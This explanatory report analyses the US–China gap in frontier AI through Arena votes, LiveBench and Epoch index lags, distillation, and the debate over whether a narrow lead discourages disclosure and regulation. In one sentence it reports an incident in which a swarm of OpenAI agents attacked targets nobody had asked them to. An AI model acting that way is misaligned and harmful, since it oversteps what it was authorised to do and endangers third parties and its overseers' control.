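# The US–China gap in frontier AI since 2025 and its effect on developers' willingness to disclose and accept rules

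## What the gap is and why it is said to matter for rules

The US–China gap in frontier AI is the difference in capability between the best models from American companies and the best from Chinese ones. A model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text, code and images until it can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given date, normally counting only those already released to the public. Until January 2025, they all appeared to come from American companies. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones of the time. Since then, observers have placed Chinese models anywhere from level with American ones to more than half a year behind.

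The size of the gap matters commercially and militarily, and it has also become part of a dispute about regulation. Some American executives and officials argue that a country with a small lead would risk losing it by slowing its own companies. Others think a close contest gives both countries their best reason to agree on limits.

### The companies

The main American developers are OpenAI (the GPT models and the ChatGPT chatbot), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Recent news reports often call Musk's company SpaceXAI. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, divides Chinese developers into large technology groups and start-ups. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, are established groups with other businesses to pay for their research. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models) and Zhipu, also known as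 Z.ai (the GLM models), are start-ups.

The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. They are also short of the specialised chips used to train and run models. The United States has required export licences for shipments of Nvidia's H100 chip to China since 2022, and Chinese developers have made up part of the shortfall by renting chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours estimates the American advantage in computing power at roughly sixteen to one, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one.

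### Benchmarks, weights and distillation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks are public, so a developer can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. A held-out, or private, benchmark avoids this by keeping its questions secret. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models trailed further on private tests than on public ones, and he suspects that their developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to, as the Hindustan Times reported in *China is having another AI moment*.

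A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight and most leading American ones closed, though this is changing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

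The distinction matters in practice for regulators. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching off access for everyone. Nobody can switch off access to weights that are already on thousands of private computers, and anyone who has those weights can remove the safeguards.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation helps mainly with post-training, the stage at which a developer refines how a model performs particular tasks. It helps less with pretraining, the earlier stage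 that builds a model's basic abilities and needs far more computing power.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and it attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding behind the leader. The term covers distillation and all the other advantages of being second, such as efficiency methods that American labs have already proven and training data that sells for much less a few months after it first appears.

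### Points and months

The distance between the countries can be measured in scores or in time. The score gap is the difference between the scores of the best American and best Chinese models on one test or index at one date. The lag is the number of months by which Chinese models trail.

Turning a score gap into a lag requires a choice, because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have identical scores. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three conventions, which an invented example makes clear. Suppose that the best American model scores 100 in January, 110 in May and 120 in September, and that the best Chinese model reaches 105 in September. The score gap is 15 points. Measured from the American model just below the Chinese one, the lag is eight months; measured from the one just above, it is four. A line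 drawn through the American scores crosses 105 in March, which makes the lag six months. (scaling01 prefers the line.)

Faster progress can widen the gap in scores without changing the gap in time. In the example, American scores rise by 2.5 points a month. If that rate doubled and the Chinese developers stayed exactly six months behind, the score gap would grow from 15 points to 30. Commentators could then correctly describe the gap as either wider or unchanged, depending on whether they measured it in points or months.

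Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single index, estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, measured by public release dates. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

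### From R1 to the delays of November 2026

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model alarmed investors, partly because DeepSeek gave it away, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking, a version built for extended reasoning, that November. In April 2026 DeepSeek previewed its V4 models, including V4 Pro. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and surprised Silicon Valley, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). K3 first ranked near the top, but by mid-September newer models from four American companies had pushed it well down the ranking.

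On 9 October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) still reported the smallest performance gap on record. But on 19 November a US Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licences for overseas data centres renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A week later a Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed people as saying that Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. They partly blamed better American defences against distillation.

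The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* concluded that the gap was likely to grow, but its evidence is mixed. It gives no source for its estimate of the new lag, and it starts from a September estimate for open-weight models in general, which Epoch AI tracks separately from the gap between countries. It also cites a large score gap on one index, whose compilers had recently changed their method. Late releases are a reason to expect a wider gap in 2027, but they don't show that the gap widened in 2026.

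### Why a small lead might work against rules

The best-known statement of the case comes from a developer. In *2028*, Anthropic wrote that if Chinese labs were level or close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models faster and to skip prudent safety steps, and governments might hesitate to pass rules for fear of falling behind. Disclosure, in this debate, means publishing information about a model's abilities, training, safety tests or failures. External rules are obligations that somebody else can check or enforce, such as laws, audits, outside evaluators and international agreements. Set out in full, the argument has three premises about the world and a fourth that is meant to follow from them:

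1. The American lead is small or shrinking.
2. Disclosure and external rules slow a developer down or help its rivals.
3. The rival will not slow down in turn.
4. So developers and their governments resist both disclosure and rules.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, summed up this view as "every month counts". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from similar premises, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for pacing, the deliberate slowing of progress in the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. He still treats the lead as a limit on how much democracies can slow down. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he wrote that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

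Whether the lead is small or shrinking (premise 1) is mostly a question for benchmarks. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that benchmark results drive decisions. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would permit a slowdown, nobody had a clear answer. On her account, American policymakers respond to a general fear of China, driven by its engineers, electricity supply and popular open models, and a wider measured gap would not necessarily calm them. If she is right, what officials and executives believe about the gap is also evidence, and those beliefs can change independently of the test results.

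Disclosure and rules could set a developer back in two ways (premise 2). Rules may delay a release, for example when an outside evaluator must finish testing first. Disclosure may give knowledge to rivals, though how much depends on what the developer publishes. A description of a training method can save a rival months of work, whereas a report that a model failed a safety test teaches the rival very little. Testing this premise therefore requires evidence of how long particular obligations delayed particular releases and what the published documents contained.

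*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI governance, says that competitors increasingly treat transparency as friction, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* sees no incentive for either government or the companies to reveal progress or constraints. Yet Chinese companies have published weights and detailed technical reports, which Brookings says helps them win users around the world. Openness can therefore help a company that is behind to compete. Sources also disagree about whether safety rules would make the US lose to China. Astral Codex Ten argues that they would not in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, and Amodei, in a statement on American AI leadership, disputed the argument that state regulation could give China the lead. He was defending SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety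 protocols.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing in the *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, take the hardest line on whether China would slow down too (premise 3). They contend that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to the terms. China's conduct under other agreements can make this claim about its intentions more or less plausible, but can't settle it. ChinaTalk looks instead at China's ability to keep up its pace. If Chinese developers owe a good part of their progress to following American ones, a slower American frontier would leave them less to follow, and they would slow down whatever Beijing wanted. Estimates of that dependence are therefore as relevant as anything Chinese officials say.

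The evidence for the predicted resistance itself (4) is what developers published, which obligations they accepted or fought, and whether either changed as the gap did. It is hard to isolate the gap as a cause because companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to dislike regulation. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, maintains that technology firms and national security figures use the "AI race" to push back against regulation. Resistance that stayed the same whether the lead was wide or narrow would fit that account better than Anthropic's. Fear of accidents, by contrast, makes developers more willing to accept rules. Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in September 2026, neither of which concerns the gap with China: AI's growing part in building its own successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to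 attack.

### Why near-equality might favour joint rules

Two months after R1, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a close contest should make both countries more interested in a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent who must run all ten miles, may sensibly race. Two runners who start side by side should call the race off if they can, since each has a serious chance of being shot. Likewise, a country that fears being permanently dominated by the other more than it wants to dominate should be less willing to race as the odds approach even.

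The obvious objection is that AI has no finishing line and that a bigger lead may bring ever bigger rewards, especially once AI speeds up its own development. Goldstein and Salib accept this but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if each step ahead is worth more than the one before, the first steps away from a tie are worth the least, and an equal opponent can cancel them by matching the effort. The country already far ahead would therefore have the most to gain from pressing on.

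All this depends on the truce being possible. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint US–Chinese laboratory that would stay at the frontier, with mutual checks modelled on those in New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, but they concede that the treaty's checks have since broken down. Anyone who shares Dodge and Hochberg's view of Beijing will think that the race cannot be called off. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes each power as wary of binding limits that might restrain it more than its rival, and notes that China's position paper on AI governance warns against any framework that might contain China's progress.

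Anthropic supports safety talks with China but expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead, because that brings influence. Goldstein and Salib would answer that such a lead also removes the leader's reason to make concessions. The two positions conflict over international agreements and much less over domestic rules. A narrow gap could well make it harder for either country to slow down alone and easier for both to slow down together, so a company that opposes a state law and supports a treaty is not necessarily inconsistent. Some agreements do not have to wait for the debate over the lead to be settled. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the two governments start from their existing understanding that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and extend the principle to biological threats that AI makes worse.

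## Public leaderboards: who holds first place and by how much

Claims that China has caught up usually rest on a public leaderboard, a ranking of models that anyone can look up. The best known is Arena, which began as the Chatbot Arena project at the University of California, Berkeley. On its general ranking, a Chinese model came within five points of first place in February 2025. The best Chinese model was 39 points behind in March 2026 and again at the end of November. That is a small difference for everyday questions, but the two countries' models are further apart on harder work.

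### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types in a question, sees answers from two random, unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Willison (2025) likens the resulting table to a chess ranking, and the arithmetic comes from chess. Arena fits a statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, to all the votes together to find the ratings that best explain who beat whom, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and about 3.1 million votes for text questions.

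The ratings form an Elo scale, on which only the difference between two models has a meaning. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, the share of votes it should win against that model, leaving ties aside, is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes, while a model that leads by 400 points should win ten votes for every one it loses, or 91%. A model that leads by 39 points should win about 56% of votes, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.556.

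Arena tries to remove votes that have little to do with quality. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters for answers that reveal which model wrote them and for users with abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from a new kind of comparison, found that those voters favoured the answer on the left, and corrected the ratings for that bias. These steps make the ratings a better measure of what users prefer, though users may still prefer an answer that is wrong.

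Arena also runs separate rankings for text, web development, images, video and agents (models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line). Users can narrow the text ranking to a single occupation or subject. A model may lead one ranking and place twentieth in another.

### The lead from 2023 to November 2026

The most cited comparison of the two countries is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It uses Arena's text ratings and concludes that the performance gap has "effectively closed". Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026) gives approximate ratings for 2023. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) published Arena's standings for autumn 2026 in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) and *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The last column of the table applies the formula above.

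| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Lead in points | Votes the American model should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4, over 1,300 | under 1,000 | over 300 | about 85% or more |
| February 2025 | o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 | 50.7% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 55.6% |
| 12–18 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,525 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 37 | 55.3% |
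| 23–29 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 39 | 55.6% |

Nearly all the narrowing happened before February 2025. The lead was wider in March 2026 than in February 2025, and it was the same in late November as in March. Stanford HAI itself says the gap shrank by early 2025 and has fluctuated at a low level since. These ratings don't support reading "effectively closed" to mean that Chinese models were still gaining in 2026.

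The November figure is also uncertain, because Arena gives a margin of error of 10 points either way for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 for K3. If the two errors are independent, the true lead is probably between about 28 and 50 points, or 54% to 57% of votes.

Stanford HAI expressed the March lead as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage has no fixed meaning, because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any predictions, and the lead would become 1.6%, or subtract 1,000 and make it 8.4%. China Daily printed the 2.7% in the same article as a 3% gap on a different test, LiveBench, as though the two were comparable.

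The chapter is inconsistent about DeepSeek-R1. One passage puts R1 five points behind OpenAI's o1, while another has DeepSeek briefly matching and surpassing the top American systems. A near-tie is the safest description of R1's position, because five points is too small a gap to settle the matter. In autumn 2025, LMArena's (since renamed Arena) *Leaderboard Overview* ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 joint first despite a similar gap between them.

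The best Chinese model is sometimes closed. In March 2026, ByteDance's closed Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was ten points ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5, the best open-weight model. The lead of closed over open-weight models had grown from 7 points in August 2024 to 49. Anyone who treats "Chinese" and "open-weight" as the same thing could mistake that growth for a widening gap between the countries, which stayed small over the same period.

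### Why small gaps in votes can hide long delays

Kimi K3 had the same rating in mid-October and late November, but it fell from 16th place to 22nd as new American models entered the ranking above it. The leading models are so close together that a few releases can push a model down several places even if its own rating doesn't change.

The gap is clearer from the age of the models above K3. Claude Opus 4.6 joined the text ranking in early February 2026. At the end of November, more than nine months later, it still had a rating of 1,503, and no Chinese model was rated as high.

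Over the same period the best American rating rose by 24 points, from 1,503 in March to 1,527. Users would prefer the November leader to the March one in 53% of votes. Votes on everyday questions respond weakly to improvements in the top models, because most models already answer such questions well. A gap of 39 points would equal about thirteen months of American progress at the March-to-November pace, but for this reason that figure is not a reliable estimate of the real lag.

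### Which first places Chinese models have held

Stanford HAI reports that the US and China have traded first place in performance rankings several times since early 2025. Its comparison of the countries gives a date for only one of these occasions, R1's near-tie. News reports and Arena's records include others, most of them in a single category.

| Date | Leaderboard and category | Chinese model | Position | How long it lasted |
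|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Arena, text overall | DeepSeek-R1 | Near-tie for first | Brief, exact dates unclear |
| November 2025 | Arena, text overall | Baidu's ERNIE | Second | Probably under two weeks |
| Late 2025 | Arena, coding | GLM-4.6 | Among the leaders | Unknown |
| June or July 2026 | Agentic coding, probably LiveBench | GLM-5.2 | First | Unknown |
| 16 July 2026 | Arena, front-end code | Kimi K3 | First, by 48 points | Probably between eleven days and seven weeks |
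| September 2026 | LiveBench, overall | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sixth | In that month's ranking |

The entries for late 2025 come from *中國大模型正躋身全球第一梯隊* (2025), by the Hong Kong news agency 中評社 (China Review News). A preview of ERNIE 5.0 joined Arena's text ranking on 7 November. Its second place probably lasted less than two weeks, because new models from xAI, Google and OpenAI followed between the 17th and the 19th.

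GLM-5.2's first place was in agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task in many steps. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) does not name the leaderboard, but the article's other scores come from LiveBench. Arena added GLM-5.2 to its text and coding rankings on 16 June. GLM-5.2 can't have led the front-end ranking, because a month later The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* described K3 as the first Chinese model to do so.

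The clearest first place on record for a Chinese model is Kimi K3's in front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see and click on. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* reports that K3 had 1,679 points on 16 July, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lead over Fable 5 implies that users preferred K3 in about 57% of votes between the two. K3's predecessor had ranked 18th. According to TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test*, K3 beat Fable 5 in five areas, including brand and marketing pages and data displays, and trailed it only in games.

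Arena records when each model joined a ranking but not who led it each day, so how long K3 led can only be estimated. Claude Opus 5 was the next new American model to join the front-end ranking, on 27 July. GPT-6 Astra, which was more than 100 points ahead of K3 in October, joined on 5 September, so K3 had almost certainly lost first place by then. In mid-October K3 was 14th with 1,654 points, 159 behind Claude Opus 5.5. Early votes may have inflated K3's original lead, as its rating later settled about 20 points below the launch figure.

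Reports of such results often leave out the category. NDTV, for example, wrote that K3 had reached the top of Arena's "AI coding leaderboard". K3 was not first on the text ranking that same week, although its result was strong for an open-weight model. It passed the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

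The two countries have traded first place in coding. The evidence for an overall Chinese lead is much weaker and depends on whether R1 was a few points ahead of or behind o1. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's composite index.

The front-end ranking also shows how much the measured gap depends on the date. The best Chinese model was 48 points ahead in mid-July but 139 behind in mid-October, so a government that set policy by this ranking would have had reason to go from alarm to confidence in three months. By late November the deficit had narrowed to 70 points, after Alibaba's Qwen4 Max entered in ninth place.

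### The LiveBench series

Bloomberg Intelligence tracks the gap on LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks rather than by user votes. ChinaTechNews reported that the best Chinese model was usually 10% to 15% behind the best American one over the year before June 2026. The gap was 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, after the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, the smallest on record.

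This series is the best evidence from a public leaderboard that the gap narrowed during 2026. Its percentages are also more meaningful than Stanford's because test scores have a meaningful zero. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the scores behind the October figure as 81.1 for V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of the American score, which rounds to 3%.

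The gap between the same two scores looks larger when measured by points missed. Anthropic's model fell 16.6 points short of full marks and DeepSeek's fell 18.9 short, about 14% more. As models approach the top of a test, stating the gap as a percentage of the total score understates the difference between them, because the remaining questions tend to be the hard ones.

The October figure also depends on a single model, V4.1 Flash, which ranked sixth. Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the report, called V4.1 Flash's performance comparable to that of the leading American systems but cautioned that such rankings shift. A gap measured between each country's best models can close with one good release, even if most Chinese developers are no closer to the lead.

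HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports a very different result from SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing project. In November 2026 SuperCLUE tested 19 models on agentic coding, mathematical reasoning, very long documents, following exact instructions and avoiding invented facts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 61.46, or 17% less, and a newer version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 58.95, or 20% less. The earlier version was 3% behind the leader on LiveBench. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the American leader was different, but so large a gap between them suggests that the choice of questions matters a great deal.

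### What votes and public tests can measure

Votes are good evidence of what people like in a model for everyday use, which matters commercially. In late November, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was 13th on Arena's ranking for software and IT questions, just 20 points behind the leader. Arena said the model offered near-frontier performance at a tenth of the price. A business choosing a model for routine work might reasonably take the cheaper one. New releases also appear on leaderboards within days, sometimes hours.

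Developers can, however, tune a model to please voters, much as they can train one on the questions of a public test. Stanford HAI warns that companies able to privately test or swap variants of a model can bias the ranking, and that training on Arena-style data raises scores on tests derived from Arena. In the best-known accusation, critics said in 2025 that the American company Meta had used specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb the leaderboard. Meta disputed this, but Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged, in an interview that Willison quotes, that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower.

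Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, which also ranks models by human votes, offers some check on Arena. In March 2026, models from OpenAI and Google shared first place, and the highest-ranked Chinese model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, shared eighth. The list did not include Dola-Seed-2.0 or GLM-5, so it may have overstated the American lead.

Voters are poor judges of hard tasks because few can tell whether a long proof is correct, and most do not ask for one. In the same month that K3 led the front-end ranking, it solved only about 39% of the expert-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and The Decoder judged it far behind in complex mathematics. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, similarly told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

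A single pair of answers is also weak evidence of reliability. A model that fails once in twenty attempts will usually look as good as one that fails once in two hundred. Arena's agent ranking is better evidence because it uses data from real sessions, such as whether users download the finished files, retry a step or express disapproval. The US–China gap is much larger on this ranking than on the text ranking. In the last week of November, IT之家 reported a net improvement score of 27.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 7.3% for the best Chinese model, Qwen4 Max, which ranked 18th.

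For regulation, the leaderboards' most serious omission is dangerous capabilities. Arena's votes and LiveBench's overall score don't measure whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen more infectious. On Arena, a model that refuses a dangerous request may even lose votes for being unhelpful. Two models with nearly the same rating could therefore pose very different risks, and specialists have to test for those abilities directly to find out.

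## Composite indices: the gap in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, which makes it possible to find when American models first reached the level of a given Chinese one. On this index, the Chinese lag behind the American trend grew from about two months when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 to about seven months with Kimi K2.5 a year later, then narrowed to about five months with Kimi K3 in July 2026.

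Epoch AI puts China's average lag behind the US at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The data for this figure end in December 2025, and every frontier model in them is American. A newer Epoch AI table, with data from 1 September 2026, gives no average for China but lists the scores and release dates needed to calculate the lag.

### How many benchmarks become one score

Averaging a model's benchmark results would be unfair, because models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. The ECI gets round this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

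expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A computer adjusts all these values together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The index is the *C* values, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are therefore meaningful, as on an Elo scale.

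Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 88%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110, the same three models would score 95%, 98% and 99%. The easy test barely separates them, so their ratings depend mostly on the hard one. This is an advantage over LiveBench's percentages, which shrink the difference between models near the top of the test.

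An index also makes it harder for developers to choose flattering tests. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. But on the ECI, K3 scored 157.3 and Sol scored 161.1.

Epoch AI estimates the error in each score by refitting the index to random samples of its benchmark results. The scores also change whenever new results come in. Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in the October 2025 table and 140.6 in the September 2026 table, although the model had not changed. Claude Opus 4's score rose by almost as much over the same period. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same table.

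### Two meanings of lag

Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking on 25 July 2025. In Epoch AI's December 2025 table it scores 145.26 points, more than any American model released before OpenAI's o3, which came out on 16 April and scores 146.76. Qwen3 was therefore about three months behind, counting from o3's release to its own.

Measuring forward from o3's release gives a much larger gap. By mid-December, eight months had already passed and no Chinese model in the table had matched o3. A government can use the first meaning of the gap to judge how close Chinese developers are today, and the second to estimate how long it has to prepare before a capability in an American model also appears in a Chinese one, possibly with open weights.

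Epoch AI describes a daily count of how long ago the leading American model last scored at or below the level of the best Chinese model, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. By this count, Qwen3's lag would start at just over three months and grow by a day every day until a sufficiently better Chinese model appeared. By mid-December it would be eight months. An average over all days therefore combines the short lags just after a Chinese release with the long ones just before the next.

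The published minimum of four months doesn't fit the daily count. R1 came out 34 days after OpenAI's o1, the first American model to score more than a point above R1, so the count should have fallen to about one month. Four months is closer to the time R1 took to pass an earlier OpenAI model, o1-mini, which had come out a little over four months before. The maximum of 14 months is also the time taken to pass a single model, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the first Chinese model that passed it in May 2024. The range is better read as a rough guide than as the exact result of the daily count.

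The scores are also uncertain. The error ranges are 141.93 to 148.42 for Qwen3 and 144.48 to 148.80 for o3, so they mostly overlap. If the American scores are right, Qwen3 could have been anywhere from four months behind the American frontier, at the bottom of its range, to level with it, at the top.

Later revisions also changed how long it took a Chinese model to match o3. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, Kimi K2 Thinking is less than a point below o3, which counts as a tie. That would put the match on 6 November 2025, less than seven months after o3. The first Chinese model to score higher was Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, more than nine months after o3.

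### Whether the lag has narrowed

The table below uses the September 2026 scores for six Chinese models, each the best from China when it came out. The fifth column gives the daily count on the day of release. The last column is based on the date when Epoch AI's trend line reached the Chinese model's score. Epoch AI fitted this straight line through the record-setting models since September 2024, all of them American.

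| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Points behind the best American model | Months since a clearly better American model came out | Months behind the American trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
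| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Both measures in months show the lag growing throughout 2025 and shrinking in 2026. By the daily count, averaged over every day and not just release days, the lag was about four months between R1's release and the end of 2025, and about six months between January and August 2026. The second average is higher because the lag was near its peak when 2026 began. Neither figure is directly comparable with the published average of seven months, which also covers 2023 and 2024.

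Chinese developers have been taking somewhat less time to match US models. They took eight months to match GPT-5, released in August 2025, and six to match Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November. K3 passed GPT-5.2 Pro after seven months and GPT-5.3 Codex after five. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026, still had no Chinese equal on 1 September, almost six months later. An average that left out unmatched models would understate how long Chinese developers take to catch up.

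Judging by the slopes of the two trend lines, however, the gap is widening. Epoch AI puts the American rate at 14 points a year. A line through the twelve Chinese models that set a national record between R1 and K3 rises by about 11 points a year. At those rates, Chinese developers would fall another two and a half months behind every year. The Chinese slope drops to between nine and ten without K3 and rises to 12 if the line starts with DeepSeek-V3, released a month before R1, but it stays below the American slope in both cases.

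A single straight line describes Chinese progress poorly, however, because the pace changed. Between the releases of K2.5 and K3, less than six months apart, the Chinese record rose by 9.1 points and the American one by 7.4. China therefore appears to be falling behind if the comparison starts in January 2025, but catching up if it starts in January 2026. The recent gain depends heavily on K3. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max followed in August with 156.4, which makes K3 look less like a fluke, but a few strong models over one summer do not establish a trend.

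On the ECI, GLM-5.2 was 8.6 months behind US models, compared with 5.1 months for K3, although the two Chinese models were released only a month apart. GLM-5.2 scored 152.0, a level US models had first reached in late September 2025, and another Chinese model, Qwen3.7-Max, had already scored higher in May. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) credited GLM-5.2 with matching the agentic abilities of models such as Claude Opus 4.8. The article contrasted Stanford's finding of near-parity, based on Arena votes, with David Sacks's estimate of a six- to nine-month US lead. The June ECI scores fit Sacks's estimate.

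The margins of error are wide enough to make these comparisons uncertain. K3's 90% range is 154.7 to 159.7, which puts it about three to seven months behind the line. GLM-5.2's puts it about seven to ten months behind. K3's range also overlaps slightly with that of Claude Fable 5, the American leader that summer. The gap's rise from two months with R1 to seven with K2.5 is easier to trust than its later fall to five, because the rise is larger and several releases in between fit the pattern.

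A composite score also leaves out how widely useful a model is. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. On that view, K3 is a greater commercial threat at five months behind than R1 was at two. In *GLM-5.3*, Interconnects is more cautious and expects the model to be narrower than Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that companies, and not only Chinese ones, commonly buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind.

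### Why a steady lag can look like a growing gap

Epoch AI found that the American frontier rose six points a year for the models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 14 points a year only for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the Chinese lag had stayed at seven months, the gap would therefore have grown from 3.5 points to about eight.

Converting points to months also matters when comparing the past with the present. In early May 2024, the best Chinese model in the table was 10.6 points and nearly 14 months behind. On the day before K3's release, the gap in points was only slightly smaller, at 8.9, but the lag had halved to about seven months.

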